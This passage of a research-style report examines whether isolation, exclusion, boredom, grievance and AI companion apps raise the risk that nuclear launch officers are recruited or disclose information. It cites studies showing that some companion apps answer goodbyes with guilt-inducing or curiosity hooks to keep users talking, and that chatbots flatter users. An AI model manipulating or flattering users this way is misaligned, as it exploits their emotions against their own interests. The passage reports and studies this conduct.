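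Herbig did not code for boredom or loneliness. The closest items on her list of personal troubles before the offense are a recent move (13 people) and living apart from a partner (8 people). By comparison, 68 had trouble with debt. All these counts are probably too low, because press accounts often leave out such details.

The motives are also uncertain. Herbig says that ranking a person's motives is subjective and warns that spies tend to justify themselves once caught. For example, someone who sold secrets to pay off a car might blame a bad boss instead.

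### What a list of spies leaves out

To estimate the risk that a disgruntled person will spy, a researcher would need to know what share of disgruntled people in similar jobs have spied. Herbig's list cannot provide that share because it omits spies who have not been caught or publicly identified, and it was never meant to count disgruntled people who did not spy.

Her figure of 28 percent is not enough to tell whether disgruntled people were more likely to spy without the share of comparable employees who were equally disgruntled. If that share was 10 percent, disgruntled people were 3.5 times as likely to spy as the rest. If it was 28 percent, the two groups were equally likely to spy. If it was 50 percent, disgruntled people were less than half as likely to spy. A share that high is plausible for the missile force of 2013, where RAND heard complaints about leaders in nearly every group.

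The same problem affects research on other kinds of harm by insiders. Herbig describes a 2006 study by Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who compared spies with people who had sabotaged their employers' computers. In most cases, stressful events such as punishment at work had contributed. Such events plausibly lead a few people to do harm, but many employees are reprimanded or have a bad year without harming anyone, and a study of only spies and saboteurs leaves them out.

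Investigators may also catch angry spies more easily than cheerful ones, because angry employees draw attention. If so, the list overstates the role of grievance.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one in every 10,000 officers would betray secrets, that half of all officers have a grievance, and that having one triples the risk. The risk would then be 1.5 in 10,000 for officers with a grievance and 0.5 in 10,000 for the rest.

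In an imaginary force of a million officers, half have a grievance. One hundred officers betray secrets, and 75 of those have a grievance. A commander who trusted any particular officer would be right 99.985 percent of the time if the officer had a grievance and 99.995 percent of the time if not. Yet anyone who studied the 100 cases afterward would find grievance in three-quarters of them and might well decide that it was the warning sign to look for.

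Dismissing everyone with a grievance would therefore make no sense. The force would lose half its people, including more than 6,600 loyal officers for every one who would have betrayed it, and would still miss a quarter of the cases. The dismissals would probably also create some new grievances.

Treating people better makes more sense. If grievance causes the extra risk, eliminating all grievance would cut the number of betrayals in the imaginary force from 100 to 50. The real force has only about 500 launch officers, so the expected number would fall from 0.05 to 0.025, a change too small to detect by counting spies, even over several decades.

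A person's actions are a much better guide than their feelings about work. Very few officers, aggrieved or not, visit a hostile embassy or send classified information to someone on a dating site. Colleagues also seem more willing to report such conduct. Herbig recounts research by Wood and Marshall-Mies, whose focus groups were reluctant to turn in coworkers but said they would if the threat was serious and clearly about security. But colleagues would first have to notice the conduct, and they could see Carey's evenings out far more easily than Slater's messages.

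## Experiments on isolation, boredom and exclusion

Experiments avoid a problem with lists of caught spies, which leave out everyone who was lonely or aggrieved and did nothing. A researcher isolates or excludes a randomly chosen half of a group of ordinary people, then tries to influence both halves in the same way. If their responses differ by more than chance would explain, the isolation or exclusion probably caused the difference.

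Researchers can try only mild kinds of influence in these experiments, though. They have measured whether people ask to hear a message again, which is close to the stage of contact, and whether their opinions change, which corresponds to the stage of changed belief. They have also asked for small favors, such as pledging money to a marching band, which is far less serious than disclosing a secret.

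### Talks about ghosts at McGill

In the early 1950s, Western governments wanted to know how Communist captors got prisoners to make false confessions. Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, offered to study monotony, a likely part of the method. Two CIA representatives attended the meeting where he made the offer. Three months later he had a secret grant from Canada's Defence Research Board, according to Canada's History.

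Hebb's colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott paid students to lie on a cot and do nothing. The students wore frosted goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. They could hear only a fan. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that some quit after one day despite a $20 wage.

After 18 hours, each student heard nine recorded talks arguing that ghosts, poltergeists and extrasensory perception are real, and could then ask to hear them again. A control group heard the same talks in a bare, lighted room. *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963) reports Bexton's 1953 finding that nine of the 14 isolated students asked for a repeat, compared with two of the 17 controls, even though the controls earned extra money for each repeat. Both groups came to believe more in psychic phenomena, but the isolated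 students' beliefs changed more.

The students' starting attitudes are less clear. Suedfeld wrote that a pilot study had found McGill undergraduates to be disbelievers. But *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) described their initial attitudes as surprisingly neutral, and quoted Bexton's remark that most of them knew little about the subject. If so, the talks filled a gap in the students' knowledge rather than overturning a conviction. A launch officer has had months of training and many alerts in which to form opinions about missile duty, so an outsider would have a harder job changing them.

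### Soldiers in the dark at Monterey

Myers and colleagues ran a much larger program for the US Army at the Presidio of Monterey in California, with full-scale experiments from 1959 to 1961. Their 551 participants were healthy enlisted men who had just finished training and scored above the Army average for intelligence, which makes them the closest match to missile crews in this research. About three-quarters volunteered for isolation. The researchers randomly picked 176 of the volunteers to spend four days alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle, while an equal number lived almost normally on the post. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early.

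The first test of influence repeated the McGill experiment with a topic on which the soldiers already had opinions, Turkey and the Turks. After 48 hours, 45 isolated men and 64 controls could each listen as often as they liked to a three-minute recording that went against their own view. The isolated men again asked for more repeats, but their opinions moved no further than those of the controls.

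The details are even less favorable to the idea that isolation weakens resistance. Averaging the group results that Myers and colleagues published gives shifts of about 1.8 points for the more intelligent isolated men and about 4.9 for the more intelligent controls. Among the less intelligent men, the shifts were about 4.3 and 4.6 respectively. Isolation therefore seems to have made the more intelligent soldiers harder to persuade and the others no easier. The groups were small, so the exact figures mean little, but nothing in them suggests that isolation made the men more open to persuasion.

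The second test measured whether men would go along with a group. After about 72 hours, each man heard short series of rapid tones, listened to three other "participants" answer, and then said which two matched. The other voices were recordings that gave the same wrong answer on six of the 18 problems. The 79 men accepted the wrong answer about 30 percent of the time, and isolation made no overall difference. Myers and colleagues found more conformity among less intelligent isolated men, but only after excluding everyone who had made no mistakes on a practice test. Because this finding comes from part of a small sample, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

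In the third test, the researchers told 124 men that they were memorizing lists of words, but the lists repeatedly paired one nationality, such as Greeks, with pleasant words and another, such as Armenians, with unpleasant ones. Among the 83 men who did not guess the purpose, those in isolation absorbed the intended attitudes more strongly than the controls did. The isolated men who did guess it tended to resist.

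When Myers and colleagues tested everyone again after the four days, the isolated men's scores had dropped a little and the controls' had risen a little, so no reliable difference remained. They could not explain why. They still listed "increased susceptibility to influence" among their conclusions, a stronger claim than their three tests support. Isolation reliably increased the men's interest in a message, but it increased attitude change in only one test, which hid its purpose, and that increase did not last.

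### Suedfeld's students at Princeton

Suedfeld suspected that the Army's recording had failed because it was too obviously propaganda and because the soldiers already had firm views. For his doctoral research at Princeton, he screened 334 student volunteers from Rutgers University and kept only those who were neutral about Turks. He told them the experiment was about learning in an unusual environment.

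Thirty students then lay in the dark and silence for about 24 hours, sipping liquid food through a tube. Another 30, the controls, spent the day in the university library and the night in a basement. Near the end, each student listened once to a passage that made a strong case for the Turks, followed by a slightly weaker case against them. The controls also lay in the dark room to hear it, so the groups differed only in how they had spent the previous day.

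On a scale from 3 to 21, the isolated students moved 2.5 points in favor of the Turks and the controls moved 0.3. This is the best evidence that a day of isolation, the length of an alert, can change what people think. Suedfeld measured the change while the students were still isolated in the dark, so nobody knows whether it lasted after they came out.

He also wanted to know who is easiest to persuade. Before the experiment, he had the students complete sentences about rules, other people and uncertainty, then used the results to sort them by how well they handled conflicting ideas. He called those who preferred simple, definite answers "concrete" and those who could hold several views together "abstract." Each condition had ten students of each kind.

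| Way of thinking | Average shift after isolation | Average shift without isolation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Intermediate | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Abstract | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.7 |

In Suedfeld's experiment, concrete thinkers were easier to persuade in both conditions. He concluded that isolation affected them much more strongly than others, but his figures don't establish this, because the differences in the last column vary no more than chance would allow.

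### Why isolation might make a message more attractive

Psychologists have proposed two effects that work together. Someone deprived of things to see and hear will welcome almost any message, and may like it more for that reason. Monotony also makes it harder to concentrate, so the person is worse at finding flaws in the message.

There is good evidence for the first effect, but isolated people did not want every kind of stimulation. Suedfeld's isolated students rated the passage more favorably than the controls did. In another of Bexton's experiments, isolated students asked for records that other people found unpleasant. The soldiers at Monterey, however, were no keener than the controls to pull a lever for music or a plain tone. When Myers and colleagues played a loud noise that a lever could silence, 70 percent of the isolated men were still pulling the lever after 20 minutes, compared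 with 23 percent of the controls. The men wanted information rather than sounds, and some did not want information either. Many seemed to cope by shutting out stimulation and waiting for the four days to end.

Support for the second effect is mixed. The isolated soldiers did worse than the controls on hard problems, such as working out a rule from examples, but not on simple arithmetic, and they were quicker to notice a faint signal. Suedfeld found that isolated and free students both remembered about 42 of the passage's 72 points, so the isolated students had evidently followed it. If isolation weakened them, it did so when they had to weigh the two sides against each other.

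The isolated volunteers may also have behaved strangely because they expected to. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*, put 20 male students, one at a time, in an ordinary, well-lit office for four hours. For half of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, asked about fainting spells, left an emergency tray in view and showed them a panic button. Without any sensory deprivation, these students did worse than the others on several tests that earlier researchers had used to detect its effects. The isolation chamber's grim reputation accounts for part of what people reported inside it, but Orne and Scheibe did not test persuasion, and Suedfeld's cover story probably protected his result from this effect to some extent.

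Only one of these early experiments used a message at all like the encouragement a lonely person might get from a friend. Suedfeld describes a 1961 experiment in which Gibby and Adams kept psychiatric patients in darkness for four hours, then played them a 14-minute tape saying they were more likeable and worthwhile than they believed. These patients' opinions of themselves improved more than those of patients who had only the tape or only the darkness. The finding may not extend to healthy officers, because the subjects were hospital patients hearing something kind from people who were treating them. It does suggest that isolation can add to the effect of praise as well as argument.

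### Five minutes of being left out

People can be excluded without being alone, and exclusion takes much less equipment to study than isolation. The usual method is a computer game called Cyberball, in which the participant tosses a ball around a screen with two other "players" controlled by the program. In one version they share the ball with the participant, and in the other they throw it to the participant a couple of times and then never again.

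Being left out hurts, even in a game with strangers that lasts about five minutes. The psychologist Kipling Williams argues that exclusion threatens people's self-esteem and their sense of belonging, of control and of being noticed at all. They then look for ways to restore these, such as pleasing the next person they meet.

Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams tested this with 65 Purdue University students in *Ostracism Increases Social Susceptibility* (2008). After the game, each student waited in another room beside someone in a marching-band T-shirt who secretly worked for the researchers and asked for a donation. This helper either asked directly, began with a few easy questions, or first requested $100, which everyone refused.

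Excluded students pledged more money than included ones, whichever approach the helper used. If exclusion had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about once in 80 such experiments. Of the excluded students, 58 percent pledged something, compared with 32 percent of the included students, but with so few people that gap could be due to chance. The pledges were only figures that students wrote on a card.

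Other researchers have found similar effects. Pfundmair (2016) lists experiments in which excluded people adopted the attitudes of possible new friends, went along with a group or followed orders. *Orders to Shoot (a Camera)* (Riva, Williams and colleagues, 2014) tested how willing 62 people were to obey an order to do something tiring in uncomfortable conditions. *How social exclusion makes radicalism flourish* (Pfundmair, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which exclusion made people easier to persuade, whether the arguments were good or bad.

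These experiments come closer than the isolation studies to the conditions an outsider would need, because the person who benefited from the exclusion was a stranger who had no part in it. But the requests were harmless, and the students had no duty to refuse them.

### Interest in extreme groups

In *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism*, Hales and Williams (2018) tested whether excluded people would also be more open to a group that most others avoid. *Ostracism and Extremism* (Pfundmair, Hales and Williams, 2024) describes their two experiments. In the first, students left out of Cyberball were more willing to attend a meeting of a campus group that wanted lower tuition fees and used legal but extreme tactics, such as blockading the campus. In the second, excluded participants were more open to joining a gang.

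Agreeing to a meeting corresponds roughly to the stage of contact, but it may also appeal to someone who just wants company for an evening. *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups* (Hales, 2014) reports a survey in which people who often felt excluded had more interest in several groups, including Scientology, the Westboro Baptist Church and Alcoholics Anonymous, which an officer could join without causing concern.

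Hales also ran an experiment in which participants had no personal contact with a recruiter, and exclusion made no difference to their interest. He suggested that the effect depends on first meeting someone from the group. This is plausible because a leaflet can't offer acceptance the way a person can. However, Pfundmair, Hales and Williams mention no recruiter in the gang experiment, which did find an effect. If Hales is right, exclusion would make an officer little more receptive to an advertisement, but might make the officer much more receptive to a conversation with a recruiter.

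The effect also seems to be stronger in people who anxiously expect rejection and react strongly to it, as several of the experiments that Pfundmair and colleagues review found. In some of those experiments, a member of a radical group welcomed the participant after the exclusion, so the welcome could have produced the interest as much as the exclusion did. This flaw is less serious for missile crews, because an outsider who wanted something would presumably be welcoming too.

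A broader review, *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2025), combined 75 samples totalling 30,082 people and found no significant overall link between psychological needs and extremism, though the results depended partly on how researchers defined the need. This casts doubt on the explanation that excluded people become interested in extreme groups because their need to belong is unmet. Exclusion could still raise that interest for some other reason, but it would be a mistake to treat an unmet need to belong as a warning sign of extremism.

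### Boredom and loneliness

Isolation and boredom are hard to separate in the early experiments, because the soldiers at Monterey found their cubicles extremely boring. *Going to Political Extremes in Response to Boredom* (Van Tilburg and Igou, 2016) studied boredom by itself. In one experiment, 97 people at an Irish university copied out either two or ten references about concrete. Among those who leaned left, people who copied ten then placed themselves further left than people who copied two. In a separate survey of 859 people in Ireland, those who were easily bored tended to hold more extreme political views.

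Van Tilburg and Igou think bored people feel that what they are doing is pointless and look to their political beliefs for meaning. If so, boredom strengthens the views people already hold rather than making them adopt an outsider's. A bored officer who believes in nuclear deterrence might come to believe in it more firmly. The participants also rated themselves within minutes of the dull task, and the survey cannot show whether boredom or extreme opinions came first.

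In *The Online Dating Romance Scam*, Buchanan and Whitty (2014) did not find that lonely people were easier targets for a false friend. They gave questionnaires to about 850 members of a dating site and about 400 members of a support site for victims. People who had fallen for a scam were more likely than others to idealize romantic partners, but they were not reliably lonelier.

The lack of a difference in loneliness is surprising, because someone who has lost money to an imaginary lover might well feel lonelier afterward. But the victims were compared with other people who used dating sites or the support site. If loneliness had led many of them there, it could have raised their risk of meeting a scammer without predicting who would believe one. Loneliness may therefore affect whether people come into contact with a scammer, while idealization may affect whether they become attached. An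 officer who scored high on a loneliness questionnaire would not necessarily be the one to send money, or anything else, to a stranger.

### Unfair treatment and misconduct at work

Grievance is hard to create in a laboratory, but researchers have surveyed it in hundreds of workplaces. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) pooled 183 studies and found that people who felt unfairly treated were more likely to report acts such as theft and retaliation against their employer. The correlations were roughly 0.3, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

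If 200 employees were split evenly by how fairly treated they feel, a correlation of 0.3 would put about 60 of the 100 who feel less fairly treated in the worse-behaved half of the workforce, compared with about 40 of the other 100. The link is real, but a manager who used it to pick out troublemakers would misjudge about two in five employees.

Cohen-Charash and Spector (2001), in *The Role of Justice in Organizations*, pooled 190 samples and found that misconduct was linked mainly to procedural injustice, meaning unfair ways of making decisions. Missile crews complained most about this in 2013, when they said that leaders ignored them. The studies mostly measured misconduct and perceived unfairness at the same time, so misconduct could partly explain the sense of unfairness. An employee who has just been punished, even deservedly, may decide that the rules are unfair.

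Stealing supplies and slacking off are also very different from helping an outsider. Helping a foreign agent would mean trusting a stranger, keeping up a deception, risking prison, and harming a country and colleagues the officer may still care about. These surveys are therefore weak evidence that aggrieved crews would take up an outsider's cause.

### The laboratory and the capsule

The isolation experiments and a missile crew's alert both involve a sealed room and last at least a day, but they have little else in common.

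| | Isolation experiments | A launch officer's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Company | None | One colleague |
| Surroundings | Darkness and silence, or blurred light and a fan | A control room with alarms, and time for books or television |
| Work | Occasional short tests | Monitoring, checklists and unplanned tasks |
| Length | Up to four days | 24 hours at a time |
| Messages from a persuader | A recording that the experimenter plays | None, as personal phones are forbidden |

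The last row matters most. In every isolation experiment, the message arrived while the person was still shut in, or within minutes of it. By the time an officer can read a message from a new acquaintance or a companion app, he has come up the elevator, eaten and talked to other people. At Monterey, the extra effect of isolation had disappeared when the men were tested after their release. So even if a day in the dark does make people more persuadable, that finding should not transfer to launch officers.

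The appetite for information might transfer in a weaker form. A person who has had a dull day with little news will probably be glad to look at a phone, and may answer a message he would otherwise have ignored. That would increase contact, but the soldiers who kept asking for the recording about Turkey show that it need not increase anything else.

Launch officers might also resist obvious manipulation. The isolated soldiers who saw through the word lists were the ones who resisted them. Launch officers get security training and have reason to wonder why a stranger is interested in their work. An outsider who never seemed to want anything would not trigger that suspicion, and neither would an app that an officer had chosen himself.

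The exclusion experiments are more relevant to missile duty because they do not depend on darkness or silence, and any squadron can leave someone out. The crews who hid the cheating at Malmstrom had the opposite problem, too much loyalty to one another. According to the exclusion research, an officer who feared losing that friendship would conform more with the crew. Leaders who don't listen may make officers feel ignored, but an officer with good friends at work still belongs to a group.

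The person to worry about would be someone whose colleagues had shut him out, such as a new lieutenant whom nobody likes or one shunned for reporting a crewmate. He might spend his week upstairs eating alone in a building full of people. Cyberball lasts five minutes and its players never meet, whereas he would see the same colleagues at every briefing for years, and the experiments do not show how he would respond to exclusion that lasts so long. Williams's theory is that people who cannot end their exclusion eventually become helpless and depressed, and someone in that state may not have the energy to answer a stranger.

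## Who turns to AI companions, and what follows

An officer whose colleagues have shut him out may feel too low to answer a stranger, but using a companion app takes much less effort. He does not have to make a good impression, and he can use it at home or on the Wi-Fi upstairs from the capsule. Researchers have studied how people come to use AI companions (the contact stage) and how attached they get (the attachment stage), but nearly all the people they studied were civilians.

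### What makes a companion attentive

Companion apps answer within seconds at any hour, which suits someone who comes off alert while his friends are at work. In *Knowing when to seek real help*, an article for an Army medical center, Minnie (2026) quotes a user who turned to AI because people "are often not available when the issues are at their worst."

Many apps also store details from earlier conversations so users don't have to explain themselves again. This may matter less than it seems. In a trial described in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found their chatbot more useful with each session, at about the same rate whether or not it had a memory.

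Warmth has a clearer effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, and most attached to a moderate one. Over the month they enjoyed the chatbot less, but their distress at the idea of losing it grew by about two percentage points a week. Human friendships can also deepen after the novelty fades, as the paper notes, so this is not alarming in itself. But an officer could find a companion hard to give up even after coming to enjoy it less.

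Companies also have a reason to design for return visits, since most companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases.

### Keeping users past goodbye

People often say goodbye to an AI companion instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a last chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond. They used an AI model to play the user, sent a goodbye after four exchanges and collected 200 replies from each app.

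On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user on the app. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on wellness and had no advertising or paid extras at the time.

The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion responded to each goodbye with one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep talking.

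| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 |
| A plea that the companion exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 |

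The hint worked so well because it made people curious. The plea sounds designed to cause guilt, but guilt did not account for the extra time or messages it produced. Some people wrote back because they were angry, and many were just being polite. In a sample of those who replied, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app.

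These gains were only a minute or so, among people paid to talk to a chatbot they had just met. The longer contact does not show attachment. The isolated soldiers at Monterey likewise kept asking for a recording that did not change their minds. A bored officer might well stay to find out what the "one more thing" was, but he might also tire of it if it happened every night.

### How many people use one

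Estimates of how many American adults have turned to AI for companionship vary widely with the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4 percent ever use a chatbot for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35 percent had tried a companion app, though only 8 percent called themselves frequent users.

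*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the share of adult internet users who use AI companions at 27 percent. The center counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of this group, or about 5 percent of adult internet users, had turned to one because they felt lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

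Most launch officers are in their twenties, an age at which people are more likely to use chatbots for company or emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7 percent of that age group use them for companionship and 20 percent for emotional support. At those rates, about 35 of the 500 or so launch officers would use a chatbot for company and about 100 for support. The real numbers could be quite different, because launch officers are graduates with steady jobs who have been screened for reliability.

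Boredom may bring more people to a companion than loneliness does. Of the users in the Elon survey, 39 percent had talked to AI when bored or while doing something else, such as cooking, and 23 percent when lonely or depressed. Most were not deeply attached. About a third considered their chatbot a friend, and 24 percent would greatly miss talking to it about personal matters, while 36 percent would not miss it at all.

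In the same survey, 39 percent of respondents had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 26 percent had discussed problems in their relationships at work with it. Only 31 percent had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that these conversations were private, so some evidently confided in AI without being confident of privacy.

### Relief from loneliness in the short term

De Freitas and colleagues had earlier tested whether companions help lonely people, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The conversations eased their loneliness, mainly by making them feel heard.

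Other trials have been less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, but that daily texting with another person worked better over time. It also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

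The app's design may matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the app without manipulative goodbyes, on university students. Loneliness fell over the semester as students got to know one another, but it fell faster among those with the app. This result may be the most relevant to a new lieutenant, who also arrives in an unfamiliar place and usually makes friends in time. But Flourish is built to support well-being, and an officer choosing an app for himself might pick a different one.

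### Does heavier use make people lonelier?

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial in which 981 adults agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine conditions.

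After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialized slightly less. Either change could have come from the season or the holidays, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. People who talked longer each day finished lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialized less, than others who had started at the same level. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may have talked more because of it.

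The assigned topics give firmer and slightly surprising evidence. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those given a free choice of topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. The experiment on relationship-seeking AI, however, found that emotional conversations deepened attachment. It is therefore still unclear whether confiding in a chatbot makes people attached to it.

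A month of regular use may also change where people look for support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day trial with the same topics and types of voice. It reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences about whom to turn to, even when they had not chosen AI.

Most conversations with a general chatbot are not about feelings. In the companion study to the MIT and OpenAI trial, Phang and colleagues (2025) found that social interaction made up only a small part of ChatGPT use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite that finding in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* and ask whether ordinary use also affects loneliness.

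Researchers recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

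The effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53 times in 100. Zhao and colleagues still found a difference two weeks after the blocking ended, though by then only 442 people answered. They accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out anyone deeply attached to a companion.

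This suggests a risk for missile crews even when no romance or secrets are involved. A new deputy who takes study questions to a chatbot instead of his crew commander may learn the material just as well but get to know the commander less.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who chose to use Character.AI, a companion platform where users talk with invented characters. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were by then using it more for companionship and telling it more about themselves. Continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, mostly because heavy users spent less time with other people.

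Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people and chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which came first. A person might turn to a chatbot because their friends have moved away. By the time of that survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI, so people often use a companion only for a while.

Together, the trials suggest that an AI companion can make a lonely evening easier, but that AI can also slightly reduce the time people spend with one another. Lonely people may use chatbots more and become lonelier as a result, but only the trial by Zhao and colleagues directly tests whether chatbot use makes people lonelier, and its participants mostly used AI for chores.

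### What is known about service members

No published survey appears to show how many launch officers, or US service members in general, use AI companions. Military sources offer advice and warnings instead.

Col. Amit Gupta, an Army psychiatrist, told Minnie that chatbots can give immediate support and encourage people to seek care. He also said they usually try to please the user, which creates "a false sense of closeness," and that people may not know where their personal information ends up. *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots* (2026), an article on Military.com, adds that chatbots may appeal to troops who hesitate to ask for help, because the chatbots feel private and free of judgment. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from data on how troops behave.

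Counterintelligence officials have been more concerned about people. After a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, the Army's intelligence chief, Lt. Gen. Anthony Hale, warned that foreign agents were posing online as recruiters and consulting firms. He saw frustrated soldiers as a particular opportunity for them, according to *Foreign agents preying on disgruntled soldiers, Army intel chief warns* (Seck, 2025). *That's not a real soldier* (Shane, 2025) covers a campaign to warn troops and their families about scammers who fabricate faces and voices with AI.

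Hale's warning shows that a senior official takes the link between grievance and recruitment seriously, but it does not show how often such approaches succeed or whether disgruntled soldiers are more likely than contented ones to respond. Both warnings were about people using false identities, not companion apps.

### Could fear of losing nuclear duty send officers to chatbots?

Some missile personnel avoided doctors in 2013, so officers today might take their health worries to a chatbot instead. Nobody has published data on whether officers under the Personnel Reliability Program do this.

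Civilian surveys show that young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice often keep it to themselves. According to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 24 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21 had asked for such advice. Of all the adolescents and young adults who had done so, 63 percent had told nobody.

But the same survey gives a reason to doubt that chatbots mainly replace doctors. Among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, 28 percent had also asked a chatbot, while the published figures imply a rate of about 17 percent for everyone else. People with a problem seem to seek help from several places at once. Civilians rarely risk their jobs by seeing a doctor, though, so the pattern could be different among launch officers.

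An officer who distrusts the clinic enough to hide insomnia from a flight surgeon might also hesitate to type it into an app when the account is in his name.

Officials try to reduce the fear of seeking help. Military Health System's *Mental health expert* (2025) relays the view of the Defense Department's security agency, DCSA, that seeking support is more likely to help a military career than harm it. DCSA was referring to clearance applicants, who get credit for being open. A launch officer also has to consider the reliability program, where treatment can still mean time off alert.

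An anonymous survey could test the hypothesis by comparing launch officers with Air Force officers of the same age who don't work under the program. If fear of suspension matters, launch officers should be more likely to take health worries only to a chatbot, and those who fear suspension most should do it most often. Comparing total chatbot use would not be enough, because launch officers might use chatbots more for other reasons, such as boredom.

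### Whether to report a chatbot

The rules on foreign contacts do not obviously cover an ordinary companion app. If a foreign intelligence service were running the app, contact with it would be reportable, but an officer would have to know or suspect this to report it. David Slater's contact claimed to be a woman in Ukraine, and that claim alone could have prompted a report. An invented character with a Ukrainian name is not a foreign national, even if the user becomes attached to it.

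Requiring officers to report every chatbot they use would not work. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots. At that rate, about 330 of 500 launch officers would have to file reports, most of them about everyday uses such as recipes or homework.

A narrower rule could cover a companion that keeps asking about an officer's work, or one he feels unable to give up. But it would work only if officers were willing to admit such things to a commander. Security staff might learn more by telling officers they can ask about an app without penalty.

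The ban on sharing classified information applies to conversations with AI companions as well as with people. It does not stop an officer from telling a companion unclassified details of his life, such as a failing marriage or a grudge against his commander.

### When a company sells the chats

A company that goes bankrupt may try to sell such details. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform along with users' chats. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reported that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected.

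According to the California attorney general, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, each linked to a user's profile. It also included internet addresses and risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. Some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians, under a privacy policy that stated, "we do not sell personal information."

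Character.AI had set an auction of user chats for December 1, including those of about 2.1 million minors. Outsiders knew little about who might buy the chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only disclosed bidder was formed one day before it was selected.

The attorneys general were worried about privacy and children, not espionage, but the case matters for anyone with a sensitive job. Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The lieutenant at Minot who cancelled his companion app in August never mentioned missiles to it. But if he had been using a service like this, the company could still hold six months of evening conversations about his wife's search for work and his own moods. A new owner or a thief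 could get to know him well by reading them.

An officer could therefore become attached to an AI companion and end up disclosing things to someone else. This could happen even if the software was not designed to draw out information about his job and the company wrote its privacy policy in good faith. A crewmate who hears the same complaints in the capsule may repeat them, but the companion service may also keep them in a searchable transcript.

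### Whether a companion could protect an officer

A companion might also make an officer harder to recruit. In the exclusion experiments, students who had been left out pledged more money to the next person who asked. If a conversation with a chatbot restored some sense of belonging, a lonely officer might have less need to please a friendly stranger. He could also describe a new online acquaintance to the chatbot and ask whether the person sounded genuine. In the Elon survey, 53 percent of users said they asked AI for advice about difficult situations with other people.

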